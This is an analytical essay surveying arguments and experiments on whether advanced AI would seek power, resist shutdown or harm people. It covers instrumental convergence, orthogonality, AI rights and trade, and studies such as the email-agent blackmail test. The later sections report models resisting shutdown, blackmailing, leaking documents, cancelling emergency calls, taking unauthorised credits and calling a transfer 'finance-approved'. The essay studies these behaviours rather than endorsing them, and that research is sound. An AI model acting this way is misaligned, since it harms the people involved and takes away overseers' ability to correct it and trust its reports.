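Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to extend the result to trained agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains that they treat every reward function that would have led to the best behaviour in training as equally likely. Training places no limit on the rewards an agent might attach to states it has never visited. If the agent enters a new situation in which it can shut down or continue to many other states, most of these reward functions favour continuing.

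Thorstad replies with the example of an albino snake that somebody has left unattended. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not wonder whether to steal this snake just because its colour is new to them. Modern AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases.

He is right that treating all the surviving reward functions as equally likely is implausible. But training can still leave more than one simple goal open, as it did for the agent that learned to head for a place instead of a coin. People therefore need to know which goals are easy to confuse in training, and they can't learn this by counting the possible goals.

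#### Requests to shut down

In the same paper, Thorstad distinguishes what an agent would prefer if left alone from what it prefers once somebody has asked it to stop. His dog wants to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to. A request to shut down also gives a machine information, because people are more likely to make one when they think something has gone wrong. A machine that cared about avoiding disasters could take the request as evidence that continuing was dangerous, and come to prefer shutting down.

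This reply works for machines that give people's interests some weight. An indifferent machine could recognize the same danger to people and carry on, because that danger does not matter to it.

Engineers can also look for goals that give no reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. Some worlds had a button that extended the run. The agents learned almost perfectly to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, and to do as well as possible in whatever time they had.

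So even if most possible goals favour staying on, designers may be able to train for one that does not. Thorstad objects that such an agent leaves the length of its run to chance even when a longer run would let it do far more good. The grid worlds are also very simple, so it is unclear whether the method would work for agents that do long and valuable jobs.

### What random desires would favour

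Gallow supposes that nobody knows what a superintelligent machine wants. He calls the machine Sia, imagines drawing her desires at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out what she would probably do.

He first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would probably help him achieve his goals, but he does not try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might well fail. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, building up a fortune first would only delay the delivery.

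Adding a cost to the earlier calculation shows how much this can matter. Let the rewards be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that staying on costs the machine c, perhaps because it must outwit its owners first. The probability that staying on is best becomes

1 − c − (1 − c^(k+1)) / (k + 1)

With nine outcomes and no cost, 90 per cent of random goals favour staying on, as before. The share falls to 60 per cent if c is 0.3, and to 40 per cent if c is 0.5. So when c is 0.5, most random goals no longer favour staying on, even though it still gives the machine nine outcomes to choose from.

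People sometimes answer that gaining power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this answer assumes something about Sia's desires. This is true of some drawbacks, such as time away from calculating π. But the risk of failure, as with the coffee robot, falls as the machine's ability grows, whatever it wants.

Gallow proves that when Sia has just two options and makes a single choice, random desires make her equally likely to prefer either one, however the options differ. With three or more options, her choices are slightly biased towards those that leave less to chance. This is because the value of an uncertain option is an average over its possible outcomes, and an average is less often extremely good or bad than a single outcome. Suppose two options each have a guaranteed outcome, and a third gives a 50 per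 cent chance of each of two other outcomes. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, the third option is best about 30 per cent of the time, and each of the guaranteed ones about 35 per cent.

Gallow finds two other biases, one towards keeping the agent's present desires and one towards having more choices later. The first confirms part of Bostrom's list, but Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources.

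The bias towards later choices is close to what Turner and colleagues found, but it can conflict with the bias against leaving things to chance, because a novel and disruptive machine may make the future less predictable by surviving. Suppose switching off has one certain outcome, while each of nine plans for staying on has a hundred equally likely outcomes of its own. The probability that one of those nine plans is best is about 56 per cent, down from 90 per cent if their outcomes were also certain. Uncertainty alone cannot reduce this below 50 per cent, because each plan for staying on still has an even chance of beating switching off.

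In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a decision that one commenter proposed. He added that anyone who disliked his way of drawing desires at random should say what distribution they would use instead. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says that "most" goals give a reason to seek power, since "most" means little without a way to count goals. Gallow concludes that the biases he found support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly, if at all.

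### Partial power and near-absolute power

Gallow also warns that a careless definition of power can make the thesis trivially true. If power means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, then everyone has a use for it, just as everyone has a use for free birthday candles. Tarsney, who responds to both Gallow and earlier work by Thorstad, thinks the thesis has more substance than this.

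In Tarsney's framework, an agent's options are lotteries, which assign a probability to every possible outcome. One position is more powerful than another if it offers every lottery that the other does and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position lets the agent improve on every lottery in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it, except in cases with a probability of zero.

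Surviving usually gives a machine more power in this sense, since it could still do nothing and leave the world roughly as it would have been without it. Free information does too, because an agent can always ignore it. The proofs are fairly simple, as Tarsney admits, but they establish more than a definition could, since they also show that such an agent will accept some small risk to gain power of the stronger kind.

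Real choices usually involve giving something up, which limits this argument. Tarsney proves that, without more information about an agent's goals, no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any single outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the others at about 8 per cent each.

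An agent that is happy with every outcome except one will take the first position to rule out the bad outcome. An agent that cares about only one outcome will take the second, because a 25 per cent chance is better than the 11 per cent the first offers. Both agents are seeking power, but nobody can predict which position a machine will choose without knowing what kind of goals it has.

The difficulty matters less the closer the power is to absolute. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would have little to gain from any other position, whatever its goals. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis is more informative about a machine with a good chance of such power, unless the machine already expects to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek it. If machines operate in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for absolute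 power and seeking more power carries great risks, the thesis may predict little about them.

This fits the coffee-robot calculation, in which a small risk of failure made an attack worthwhile. It also means that observing today's systems may not settle the matter, because a system with no realistic chance of near-absolute power has less reason to seek it.

An agent can also gain power without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so eager to please that they would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody has lost any. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. A machine whose goal required land for solar panels would compete with farmers who wanted it for wheat, but one whose goal was to prove theorems on its own computer might compete with nobody for a long time.

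### Having a reason and acting on it

A reason does not have to be decisive. A woman who needs money has a reason to rob a bank, even if she has much better reasons not to and never seriously considers it. So the weakest of Thorstad's three claims, that power would help with many goals, is enough to rebut the view that a machine without hostility would have no reason to harm anyone. If the machine can get more of what it wants by taking something people need, or by preventing them from correcting it, it has a reason to do so. Gallow finds this kind of claim plausible for some items on Bostrom's list, and Thorstad criticizes the stronger claims.

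The strong form of the harmlessness claim is that no machine would ever do serious harm. Refuting it takes more than showing that a machine could have a reason to harm people, because a reason that is always outweighed leads to no harm. Someone must show that a machine could have goals for which that reason outweighs the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot is one example, since its objective gives no weight to some of the things people value. One example is enough to refute the claim, whether or not most goals are like this.

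Predicting catastrophe requires the strongest claim, that the machines people actually build would pursue power until humanity had lost control, and also requires that they succeed. Neither Turner and colleagues' theorem nor Tarsney's proofs establish this, because they concern shuffled or randomly drawn goals, while real machines get their goals from training. Tarsney does not claim otherwise, and says it is unclear whether removing a tendency to seek power will be difficult.

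But people can have good reason to worry about a disaster they do not expect. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about". Even a 5 per cent chance would be far higher than the risk most people would accept from an aircraft or a nuclear power station. Thorstad could reply that nobody has given good evidence for 5 per cent either, and that estimating the chance requires studying how machines acquire their goals.

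## Whether a highly intelligent machine would choose to treat people well

Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he cares about other people, and an indifferent machine would not have that reason. But a very intelligent machine might not stay indifferent. Some people expect it to work out that harming people is wrong. Others expect it to find that working with people benefits it more than fighting them. If either group is right, a machine could find power useful and still be safe.

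### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It is a challenge to the view that intelligence brings morality. Bostrom (2012) introduced the term in *The Superintelligent Will*. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and his main argument is that this skill can serve any goal. A program that plans routes will guide an ambulance to a hospital or a getaway car to an airport, and making it better at planning doesn't change the destination. Similarly, he thinks a superintelligent machine could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on a particular island.

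He allows a few exceptions. A very simple machine might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, which gives the thesis some support. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact about ethics and still not care. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have other desires strong enough to override any moral belief, or become extremely intelligent without forming the beliefs that would motivate it. It might also be so unlike a person that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

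Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning, and Bostrom's thesis is only about that kind of ability.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not make it easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal one likes. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* rightly criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then treating it as if it showed that hostile AI is likely. A possible outcome can be very unlikely, as when a shuffled pack of cards comes out in perfect order. The thesis implies that intelligence does not guarantee that a machine will be good, but it does not settle how often intelligent machines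 will be good.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that intelligence and values are so separate in practice. In living things they evolved together, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But even if machines developed in a similar way, their values might concern their own survival rather than the welfare of people, just as a tiger's values do not protect the deer it hunts.

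### From moral truth to good behaviour

The argument that a superintelligent machine would be good needs more than a link between intelligence and values of some kind. It needs something like this:

1. There are moral truths that hold for every agent, and they forbid doing serious harm to people.
2. A superintelligent machine would discover them.
3. Any agent that knew them would be moved to obey them, whatever else it wanted.
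4. Therefore, a superintelligent machine would not do serious harm to people.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the required combination of moral truth, knowledge and motivation the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it.

Many philosophers accept the first claim in Premise 1, that there are moral truths, but those truths might not favour people. Häggström recalls a case Bostrom discusses, in which the right action is always the one that produces the most pleasure. A machine that acted on this would have a moral reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains would almost certainly not be the best design, so it would replace them. Bostrom suggested a compromise, setting aside the Milky Way for people and leaving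 the other hundred billion or so galaxies for pleasure, but a machine certain of its morality might not agree to it.

Premise 2 assumes that intelligence is enough to discover moral truths. Bostrom allows that grasping them may require some other faculty. Someone who has never seen colour can master the physics of light without knowing what red looks like, and a machine might similarly know everything people say about cruelty without understanding what is wrong with it. A machine might also be able to discover moral truths but have no reason to look for them.

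Premise 3 seems the most doubtful, since people often do what they believe is wrong. Häggström mentions a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for heroin. A defender can answer that the addict does feel some pull towards leaving her money alone, but his craving is stronger. On that account, moral knowledge only has to produce *some* motive, whereas the premise requires one that outweighs everything else the machine wants.

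Häggström also gives a reason to expect a machine to keep a bad goal. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, because it has no other standard. Switching would nearly always produce fewer, so the machine would reject the change.

There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maker agrees because that way there will be more paperclips. It changes its goal because of a threat, without any moral insight. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) treats its counterexamples as refuting only a strong version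 of the thesis, on which intelligence and goals can be combined freely in any environment. They do not refute the weaker claim that nearly every combination is possible in some environment.

Häggström admits that his reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a fixed final goal, which a believer in moral convergence denies. He therefore claims only that nobody can be sure of the view, not that he has refuted it. Suppose someone gives premise 1 a 60 per cent chance of being true, premise 2 a 60 per cent chance if premise 1 is true, and premise 3 a 60 per cent chance if both are. The probability that all three are true is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, so she should not rely on the conclusion even though she finds each step more likely than not.

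### Whether the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, attack from another side. They do not try to show that superintelligent machines would be good, and argue instead that the usual case for danger is unsound. Swoboda and colleagues name their paper as one of the few scholarly exceptions in a debate where most criticism of the risk appears in the popular media. Müller and Cannon state the case as follows:

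1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. In premise 1 it means general intelligence, the whole range of human cognitive abilities and more. People can reflect on their goals and give up bad ones, so a machine that exceeds them at everything should be able to do that too. In premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, skill at reaching a goal that somebody else has set.

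An obvious way to repair the argument is to use instrumental intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon reply that a machine with only this ability would consider nothing beyond its task, as chess programs do. To become dangerous, it would have to think about the world outside the game and notice that someone could switch it off. They imagine a greatly improved Go program. People who fear AI expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon see no reason why it would have the first kind of thought but not the second.

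Häggström replies that the machine can consider both, but that considering a thought doesn't mean accepting it. A more intelligent machine will reject more falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "more important" means "leads to more wins at Go", then it is false that anything is more important than winning at Go. If it means "more important according to an objective morality", the machine may agree and keep playing, unless the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. He concludes that the case for danger requires only instrumental intelligence.

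Häggström's argument is the stronger one here. A burglar who considers the neighbours, the police and the price of silver as well as the lock has widened his view a great deal without asking whether he should be a burglar. Looking for anything that might affect a goal is part of pursuing it well, and an agent can be very good at this without questioning the goal itself.

Müller and Cannon are right that people sometimes reason their way to better goals. A man who wants both to get rich and to be a good father may notice that he never sees his children, and change jobs. He can do this because he has several goals and can judge one by another. A machine with a mixture of goals, some of them humane, might reflect in the same way. Whether it ended up treating people better would depend on which goals it started with and how strong they were.

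Even if correct, their objection would not show that a highly intelligent machine would be harmless. They say that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. They also concede that they may be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating.

### Language models and what people mean

Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing about what people value. This gives them an advantage over Wiener's bottle factory and the monkey's paw, which carried out instructions without any idea of what the person wanted.

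Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base an argument for safety on this in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They define a language agent as a program that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences in a file. In one experiment they describe, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One of them, Sam Moore, started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it persuading his neighbours to vote for him.

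They contrast language agents with older methods, which need a mathematical reward. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for raising the bottom of the red brick, so the robot learned to turn the brick upside down. A language agent can read "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and use common sense. People can also add rules such as "Do not harm humans" and read the agent's plans before it acts.

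Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate how much this might matter with Carlsmith's estimates for the last four steps of his argument, given that somebody builds AGI:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

If language agents reduce the first and third numbers by nine-tenths and the second by half, the risk falls from 10 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. If they reduce the three numbers by a half, a quarter and a half respectively, it falls to about 1.9 per cent. These figures are only examples, because precise probabilities are hard to assign, and the result depends heavily on the size of the reductions.

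Thorstad ran a small test based on an example from Russell, in which a superintelligent machine with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with this goal, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives and end suffering.

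This is good evidence that the model understood the instruction better than Russell's machine did, but weaker evidence about what a machine would do. Thorstad pointed out the plan himself, and the model only had to say that it was terrible. It had no laboratory in which to carry out the plan, and it gave up nothing by refusing.

#### Understanding a value and acting on it

A con man understands honesty very well. He has to know what his victims think a trustworthy person would say, and he may know it better than they do, but he lacks a strong enough desire to be honest. Similarly, a machine could predict which actions people would object to and use that prediction to hide those actions.

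Understanding still helps a great deal. A machine that wants to do what people mean can only succeed if it knows what they mean, and this knowledge once looked very hard to give it. But somebody also has to make the machine want to do what people mean. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a case of understanding without the right motivation. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, understood the question it was asked but gave the wrong kind of help, explaining how to steal without getting caught.

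They also consider whether the language model inside an agent might have its own goals. They think it would struggle to pursue them secretly, because nobody tells it that its answers are controlling an agent, it does not learn while the agent runs, and anything it saved for later would be in a file people can read.

This was a reasonable answer for the agents they described, which added files and instructions to an existing model. Developers now also train models by rewarding them for completing long tasks, so models can learn to act as agents, and a badly chosen reward can shape what they do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini partly foresaw this, warning that companies would have a reason to invest in systems trained by reward if these outperformed language agents. Their argument is therefore more reassuring about the design they described than about the systems companies sell.

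The worry that obedient machines make misuse easier also applies to language agents. Yum raised it, and Kirk-Giannini answered that the paper's central claim was only about catastrophes in which people lose control of AI.

### Whether trade would protect people

A machine without morality might still treat people well if it gained by doing so. One reason to expect this is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

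Suppose a machine can write 60 reports or clean 6 rooms in an hour, and a woman can write one report or clean one room. The machine is better at both jobs. But in the time it takes to clean a room, the machine could write 10 reports, while she could write only one. If the machine gives her 5 reports for each room she cleans, it ends up with 5 more reports per room than if it had done the cleaning, and she gets five times as many reports as she could write herself. If the machine wrote faster, it could gain even more from her help.

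This argument shows that trade is better than leaving each other alone, but not that it is better than taking what the other side has. The woman needs food, a home and energy to live and work, and the machine may have a use for the land and electricity that provide them. Suppose she cleans 8 rooms a day. To clean them itself, the machine would have to give up writing 80 reports, so her work is worth at most 80 reports to it, even if she works for free. If the resources that support her for a day could run another copy of the machine for two hours, that copy would write 120 reports. The machine would then gain more by taking her resources than by trading with her, even though she still has a comparative advantage in cleaning rooms.

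Something similar happened to working horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s, and roughly a quarter of its cropland went to feeding them. By 1960 it had about 3 million. Farmers had nothing against horses, and horses could still pull ploughs as well as before. But tractors did most of the work better, and a horse's remaining work was often worth less than its feed.

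People own things, which gives them an advantage horses never had. If the woman owns her land and the law protects it, a machine that wants the land has to make her an offer, and she can refuse it or sell and become rich. If she rents, machines may bid the rent far above what she earns by cleaning. In both cases, how she fares depends much less on how useful she is than on whether somebody can enforce the rules against a machine that would rather not pay.

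#### Coexistence in nature

Another reason for optimism is that species with different interests rarely wipe each other out. Some help each other, as people and bees do. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone and catch rodents instead. Other species avoid each other. A swimmer who sees a jellyfish usually swims around it, since trying to exterminate jellyfish would waste effort. Most species ignore each other, as people ignore most plankton. On this view, a machine with the wrong goals would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them.

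Counting relationships in this way makes the odds look better than they are. People ignore plankton as elephants ignore gnats, which is little evidence of what happens when a stronger species wants a weaker one's home. People have been indifferent to most of the animals in the rainforests they cleared. Defenders of the argument accept that indifference can be destructive, and that the outcome then depends on what the machine wants.

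They also argue that greater ability makes it easier to avoid people as well as to attack them, so it gives no reason to expect more attacks. But greater ability may not reduce the losses from each equally. Suppose a machine would lose 100 units of resources by attacking people, mostly because they would fight back, and 15 by avoiding them, made up of 10 in effort and 5 in land it has to do without. A machine a hundred times more able might lose only 1 unit by attacking. Avoiding people would now take only 0.1 in effort, but the machine would still go without the land, so it would lose 5.1 in total, which is more than it would lose by attacking.

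The optimists can reply that a very able machine might not need that land, because it could invent a better source of energy or find one elsewhere. That is possible and would help, but people would then be safe only while taking their resources was harder than finding others.

People may find it easier to cooperate with machines than with animals. Grace has asked why people don't trade with ants, which could do useful work in spaces too small for a person. The main obstacle is probably that people can't explain the job to an ant, whereas people and machines can already talk to each other. But being useful can lead to a life that few people would choose. Some defenders of this argument consider it acceptable for machines to domesticate people, much as people keep pedigree cats. Those cats may be well fed, but their owners control their breeding.

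### Giving AI systems legal rights

If peace depends on trade, people might try to make trade with machines more secure. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that the law let AGI systems make contracts, own property and sue for certain harms. Corporations already have these rights without anyone having to believe that they have feelings.

Salib and Goldstein first consider what would happen without such rights. A company that owns a partly misaligned system has good reason to switch it off or reprogram it, since a replacement whose goals overlap 80 per cent with the company's is worth much more than one whose goals overlap 40 per cent. The system can expect this, so it has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people another reason to act quickly. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking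 even though both would prefer peace.

Suppose that peace is worth 3 to each side and war is worth 1. If only one side attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whether the other side stays peaceful (4 instead of 3) or attacks too (1 instead of 0). Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1 each.

Threatening the machine with punishment would add little, because it already expects to be switched off. Salib and Goldstein doubt that people could convince it that they would keep a promise not to switch it off as AI became more capable. A right not to be switched off would also help the machine only at people's expense. *Beyond Control*, a summary of their article, warns that a peace based on such promises could collapse after the slightest change in the balance of power.

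Contracts work differently because both sides gain from each one. People might give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a disease, then make more bargains. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless because the victim of a breach would not survive to sue. But a court can enforce small bargains, and billions of them would give both sides valuable future trade to lose. If that trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 10, attacking a peaceful opponent for a payoff of 4 is worse than staying at peace.

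Even then, trade does not remove the danger of war. If one side is going to attack anyway, the other still gets a payoff of 1 by attacking first, instead of 0 by holding back. Each side has to trust that the other also prefers peace, and a false alarm could start a war.

The value of 4 for a successful attack also depends on the assumption that the winner loses the benefits of trade. If a machine could seize everything people own and do all their work itself, an attack might be worth 20 to it, and trade worth 10 would not stop it. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for longer than many suppose, because people may keep a comparative advantage even after machines become better at every valuable task. That would make trade with people worthwhile, but it might still be worth less to the machine than taking what they own, just as the woman's work cleaning rooms may be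 worth less than her land.

Property rights might even change the balance of power. A machine that trades well for twenty years could come to own a large share of the world's computers and factories, and need people much less. If it expected this, it might keep every contract only until it could safely stop. People might expect it too, and attack while they still could. Salib and Goldstein discuss many ways in which conflict could still arise even with these rights. They see the rights as a foundation for further laws that would place duties on AI systems directly. Those laws would also need somebody strong enough to enforce them.

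## What experiments and incidents show about motive and harm

Proofs about randomly chosen goals cannot show what trained systems do, so researchers have put AI models in situations where breaking a rule or hurting somebody would help them reach a goal. In July 2026, AI agents also broke rules in ways nobody had planned, and their targets were real. The apparent motive matters in each case. A system that does harm only to finish a job is dangerous without being hostile. The harm reveals much less about a system's goals if the system misread its instructions or was acting out a story.

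### When harm is the only way to reach a goal

In Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional company's email. Each model played an assistant named Alex, whose main goal was to serve American interests. It could learn from the emails that the company no longer shared this goal, that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex that afternoon with a system that had different goals, and that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers made honest alternatives look hopeless, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind. Most of the models tried blackmail, though the researchers never suggested it.

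The researchers then changed the story to find out why. In one version, they gave the model no particular goal and said that its replacement would have the same priorities. In another, the company's aims still conflicted with the model's, but the emails guaranteed that nobody would replace it. In that version, a rival company that claimed to share the model's goal asked it for secret documents. The table shows how often some of the models did harm, as a percentage of 100 runs.

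| Model | Blackmail, successor with different goals | Blackmail, successor with the same goals | Leak, no replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |

GPT-4.1 behaved as though only its goal mattered. It never blackmailed Kyle when it had no goal to protect, but it nearly always leaked the documents when doing so would serve its goal, even though its own position was safe. Claude Opus 4 usually blackmailed him even when told that its successor would have the same priorities. In their written reasoning, some models doubted this promise, and others asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how much of this behavior came from a desire to survive and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

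The models showed little sign of hostility. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only misconduct was a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick. A model whose goal was to hurt Kyle could still have used the affair against him in that version.

In a more extreme version, Kyle was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the call to emergency services. Five of the ten models tested cancelled it in more than 80 per cent of runs. Anthropic calls the scenario extremely contrived.

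The main alternative explanation is that the scenario steered the models toward harm. The researchers gave them a choice between failure and harm, and placed the affair right beside the news of the replacement. A model that has learned from fiction may have treated the affair as a plot detail it was meant to use. Anthropic acknowledges both problems, and said at the time that it knew of no case of a model behaving this way in real use.

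Anthropic has since reduced blackmail through training. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that training on examples of AI safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate in one test from 65 to 19 per cent, and that recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. Giving a model goals therefore does not inevitably lead to blackmail. But the original test is now famous, so newer models' training data may include descriptions of it. Anthropic also found other misconduct in newer tests, including secret tampering with code.

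### Whether models resist being switched off

Thorstad describes an experiment by Palisade Research, which looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would switch them off. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

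An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When Schlatter and colleagues told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, its rate also fell to 2 per cent. Chin reports a rate of about 90 per cent for Grok 4 despite a strong instruction. Palisade varied the wording and position of its instructions, which may explain the difference.

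Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, offers a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The original researchers had told the models both to finish the maths and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. In a similar experiment, Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it asked for the next problem at once. With an instruction to allow shutdown, it complied in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs. When they made clear that this instruction overrode the maths, it complied every time, even when they told it that they would wipe it and install a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs.

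Rajamanoharan and Nanda also returned to the less clear instructions and asked for the shutdown after the maths was finished. All three models complied every time. This is good evidence against a survival drive, because a system that wanted to stay on for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist after the last problem as before it. Palisade's researchers also attribute most of the resistance to something like a drive to complete tasks.

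But Russell's coffee robot has no survival drive either. It resists shutdown because it still has coffee to deliver, much as the models did when they had maths problems left. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post similarly objected that this kind of reasoning is what people worry about, and that clear instructions suppress it only in cases somebody thought of. Another participant replied that the models had protected one task, which is different from a general tendency to preserve themselves. The experiment supports only the narrower finding. A general tendency would be more dangerous, since it could appear even when a system had no unfinished job.

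Google DeepMind treats the behaviour as an accident caused by unclear instructions, not as a model pursuing its own agenda. That seems right about the motive, but people often give unclear instructions. Perfect results in 1,000 runs also don't rule out rare failures. If the true failure rate were 0.3 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), but a million such decisions would include about 3,000 failures.

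#### Models that judge their own replacement

Asking a model whether it wants to survive reveals little, because developers train models to deny it. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistency instead. They showed a model the test scores of an old AI system and a slightly better new one, then asked twice whether to replace the old one, telling the model once that it was the old system and once that it was the new one. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 such scenarios in which the model recommended itself both times.

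The score is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended itself both times, so a consistent judge would score 0 per cent. The 23 models ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4, and 13 scored above 40 per cent. When playing the old system, the models often invented costs of switching that they dismissed when playing the new one. Random answers would produce a score of 25 per cent, but the models would then also have recommended the other system both times in 25 per cent of scenarios, and they almost never did.

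The models were clearly biased, but it is less clear that they were trying to preserve themselves. Neither system was the model that was answering. The researchers had assigned the model a side, and it may have argued for that side as a barrister argues for a client. The bias was strongest when the systems' scores were close, which fits this explanation, because an advocate has more to say when the evidence is balanced. More reasoning before the answer reduced the bias. Qwen3-8B's bias score was 85.6 per cent without a reasoning step and 41.6 per cent with one.

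Whatever its cause, the bias would be a problem if a company asked a model to advise on its own replacement.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Office work rarely involves affairs or imminent deletion. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven more routine jobs, such as keeping a computing service within its budget. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut. In the budget job, the official procedure was to ask for an extension, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each model did eight versions of every job three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

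The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Two of the eight versions permitted the shortcut, so taking it in those versions did not break a rule. The published differences between versions imply that about 18 of the 86 cases came from those two. Excluding those two versions, the rate is about 68 in 1,260, or 5.4 per cent.

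The differences between the versions are better evidence about motive than the total is. When the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, the models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the procedure could not succeed, they took the shortcut in 37 of 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Telling them that the job was critical made no difference. In the two versions that permitted the shortcut, the models took it far more often when it helped with the job than when it was useless.

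In most of the cases that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined, the model tried the official procedure and opened the relevant policy before breaking it. A system that broke rules to finish its work would behave this way. One model, short of credits, took 500 from another team and reported that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall but reported the problem and left the job unfinished. Some models also misdescribed what they had done. One called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved".

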